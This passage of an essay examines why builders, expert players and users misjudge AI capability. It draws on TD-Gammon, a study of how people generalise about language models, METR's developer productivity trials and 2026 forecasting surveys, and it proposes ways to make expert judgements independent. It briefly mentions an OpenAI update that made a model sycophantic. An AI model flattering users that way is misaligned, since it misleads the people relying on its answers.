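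TD-Gammon played out these positions itself, so its errors could have biased the results towards the moves it chose. Tesauro replies that even rollouts by much weaker programs had proved reliable for most positions. The tournament successes with the split play are more independent evidence, though players who adopt new ideas early may be better than average.

Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of the program's games, using rollouts for the difficult decisions. He concluded that its positional judgement was "far better than mine" but that people could still beat it in technical endings by calculating. This is a model of useful expert evidence because Woolsey identified where the program is strong and weak and how to check. He also wrote that the machine learned from experience in much the same way as people, but he couldn't tell that from its games.

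Tesauro, who built TD-Gammon, credited much of its success to the learning method, but even that explanation was open to question. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair instead used simple hill-climbing, in which a slightly altered network plays the current champion and the champion changes only if it loses. This also produced a competitive player. Their player may have been weaker than TD-Gammon, but its success suggests that something about backgammon and self-play contributed to TD-Gammon's success. Tesauro himself had suggested that the dice helped by exposing the network to a wide variety of positions.

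### Expecting a machine to be skilled the way people are

When people lack experience of a system, they have to generalise from the little they have seen. If a language model can answer university physics questions, they may assume it can also do primary-school arithmetic, which would almost certainly be true of a person but may be false of the model.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) give an example of how a more capable model can do worse in use because users misjudge what it can do. One model answers all arithmetic questions correctly but no others. A second also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. The same user concludes that the second is good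 at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model gets a third of the questions wrong.

The researchers surveyed paid volunteers online to find out how people generalise. Each volunteer estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, in two standard collections.

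For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, BERT, a small language model, could predict the change fairly well from the text. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one.

The researchers then used BERT as a stand-in for human judges and compared its predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. The comparison depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses α. Using the model is worthwhile only if the chance p that it is right satisfies

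p ≥ α / (1 + α).

The threshold is 50 per cent when α = 1 and 99 per cent when α = 99. The table gives the accuracy of people's predicted beliefs at three thresholds, with 1 meaning perfect accuracy.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

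GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. It answered more questions correctly than the others, but its successes made people too confident about the questions it would fail. In one example, people who saw Llama-2 work out an economic quantity expected it to get a line of basic arithmetic right, but it didn't. In another, it kept track of which footballers had swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

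The differences at the 99 per cent threshold are small, and each model's score comes from only 500 pairs of questions. The models are also old, and the volunteers were not experts and saw one answer at a time. We can therefore only guess whether grandmasters make the same kind of error, but the documented cases look similar. Kasparov saw Deep Blue handle a slow positional problem superbly and assumed that it would not miss a draw. Go professionals saw AlphaGo waste points and took this as a sign of weakness, as they would have with a human player.

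### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 programmers judged an AI tool they had just used. They were developers of large open-source projects and had worked on those projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

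| Judgement or measurement | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken about 80. The confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 39 per cent longer, but even the lower end contradicts every forecast in the table. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI laboratories, so builders made the mistake too.

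The likely reason is that the developers did each task only once, so they got no feedback on how long it would have taken the other way. Someone can learn a great deal about code from years of programming without ever getting that comparison.

More practice with the tools or better prompts might have changed the result, so it does not measure the capability of the models. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before. The result was also soon out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

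These figures probably understate the benefit. In the study, 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much.

Developers' forecasts may still contain useful information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers could partly tell which tasks suited AI, even though they misjudged the size of the effect.

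People who know about this kind of error may correct for it. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. On a separate question about the value of their work, METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects this is because they remembered the trial, though they may have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

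### Where builders go wrong

Someone who knows a system's parts may doubt, with seemingly good reason, that the whole can do anything remarkable. For example, TD-Gammon's estimates of backgammon positions were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and choosing between good moves often requires finer distinctions than that. An engineer who had measured only those errors would have expected poor play. But the errors were nearly the same for similar positions. If two moves are really worth 0.10 and 0.05 points and the network rates them at 0.25 and 0.20, it still picks the better move, even though both ratings are 0.15 points too high.

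Tesauro had seen the program play and did not make this mistake, though he wrote that it played well beyond the level earlier research would have led anyone to expect. OpenAI made a related error with its sycophantic update when it approved changes that each looked beneficial alone. Nobody seems to have measured how often builders misjudge a whole from its parts, so we can only conjecture that this is a common cause of error.

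There is much better evidence that builders test only for problems they have thought of. KataGo's developer had not tested surrounded rings, and OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. Running more tests of the wrong kind can make a builder more confident without revealing such problems.

Commercial interest gives builders a motive to present their systems as capable and safe. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. A commercial motive does not prove that builders are wrong, however. When an OpenAI executive wrongly announced new solutions to Erdős problems, a misread label was enough to explain the mistake. OpenAI also later lowered its own count of correct First Proof solutions. Commercial interest more plausibly affects what companies publish than what their engineers believe, but outsiders can do little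 to check this.

### Where expert users go wrong

Experts have a stake too, since a strong machine can make their skill look less special. But there is little evidence that this distorts their judgement. Lee Sedol's prediction that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 might have come partly from pride, but he had also seen games in which it played badly. Robertie and Woolsey praised a backgammon program even though they had as much reason as anyone to belittle it.

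Small samples are a better-documented problem. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1969 study in which trained statisticians, including two textbook authors, relied on intuition to decide how much data an experiment needed and got it wrong, although they knew how to calculate it. Chess and Go players have no such training and usually see only a handful of games, so a few vivid moves can influence them more than they should, as Deep Blue's bishop move did.

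Experts also judge versions that are later replaced. Go professionals studied the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, but Lee played the March 2016 version. An earlier review of research on professions, cited by Kahneman and Klein, found that expertise develops more readily when the thing being judged stays the same. AI systems change every few months, so what someone learns about one version may be wrong for the next. Robertie dealt with this by playing a later version of TD-Gammon. He had estimated that the first version would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to the best players, and he put the later one within a few hundredths of a point of them.

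### Forecasts in 2026

Builders and outsiders disagree more about the future of AI than about its present. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its staff. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5 per cent of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current job by then.

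The staff may be right because they see unreleased models and work with AI all day. They may also be unrepresentative, since people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company. Three months after the survey, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which supports the staff's view. The proof can't settle the question because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but it makes a discovery of that standard in another field by 2030 look much more likely.

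Outside experts and superforecasters gave more distant dates for a different milestone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes superforecasters as people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In a survey in April and May 2026, members of that panel estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

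Those dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The chance of it happening by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The milestone is also much harder to reach than the one in Anthropic's survey, because a system could make a great discovery while still being worse than a good lawyer or accountant. The staff's forecast and the experts' are therefore compatible.

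The panel also forecast how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. METR, which tracks this, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was less than half an hour short of the other two, with more than seven months left.

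All three groups seem to have underestimated how fast progress would be, and the superforecasters' record on other questions gave them little advantage. Anthropic's staff could have tested the model before anyone outside did, so they had better evidence on this question. Nobody has comparable evidence about 2050. Kahneman and Klein cite research finding that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, probably because the task is impossible.

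Even one person's forecasts can reverse quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* describes how the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

### Combining two reports

Suppose someone wants to know whether a new chess network looks several moves ahead in most positions. They start by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 4. The network's builder says yes, and so does a grandmaster who has studied its games.

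How much each report should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the report would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the builder is twice as likely to say yes if the network really looks ahead, and the grandmaster is five times as likely. (These numbers are invented.) If the two judged independently, the odds become

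1/4 × 2 × 5 = 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5 ≈ 71 per cent.

Now suppose the grandmaster had heard the builder's claim before looking at the games. On their own, they might have said yes 50 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent if it were false. Having heard the claim, they say yes 90 per cent of the time if it is true but also 60 per cent if it is false, because they now find look-ahead wherever they search for it. The ratio falls from 5 to 1.5, and the odds become

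1/4 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75 ≈ 43 per cent.

The builder's report alone would have raised the probability to 33 per cent. The influenced grandmaster therefore adds only 10 percentage points, whereas an independent one would have added 38. Someone who multiplied the odds by 5 in both cases would be far too confident.

With the same numbers, disagreement is more informative from an influenced expert than from an independent one. If the grandmaster says no after hearing the builder say yes, the ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the probability falls to 11 per cent. A no from a grandmaster who hadn't heard the builder's view would leave it at 22 per cent.

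Even two judges who have never spoken can form opinions that aren't independent, if they studied the same few games or relied on the same benchmark. Kahneman and Klein warn that people tend to be overconfident when their evidence is weak but consistent, and repeated reports from one source easily produce this overconfidence.

### Making the evidence more independent

An expert should therefore judge the system before hearing what its builder thinks of it, and preferably without knowing which system or version it is. The referees in First Proof's second round did not know which system had written each proof. But an expert who never hears from the builder misses useful information. Lee Sedol made a better forecast after Google explained how AlphaGo worked. The simplest solution is to record the expert's judgement both before and after the builder explains the system. The builder can likewise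 write down a prediction before seeing the expert's analysis.

Written predictions matter because memory is unreliable. Becker and colleagues could compare the developers' beliefs with the results only because they had collected forecasts before each coin flip. They also paid outside experts for accuracy. Each expert guessed the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, and earned

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − guess)²),

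or nothing if that was negative. Someone who expected tasks to take 38 per cent less time would have guessed about 1.61. The true ratio was about 0.84, so they would have earned about $20. A payment like this gives people a reason to report what they really expect instead of what sounds impressive or safe.

Testers should also use several methods to elicit the ability, chosen so that they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. With a language model that plays chess, they could give it a bare list of moves, describe the board, and fine-tune it a little. They should also include systems known to lack the ability. Otherwise they can't estimate how often a judge wrongly credits a system with it, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

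Finally, someone has to compare the predictions with what happened. Rollouts made this comparison possible for backgammon moves, and random assignment made it possible for programmers. After a few dozen predictions, a judge's likelihood ratio can be estimated from their record instead of guessed. The builder also needs to keep the tested version running until the results are in. IBM dismantled Deep Blue, so nobody could rerun it on the disputed positions.
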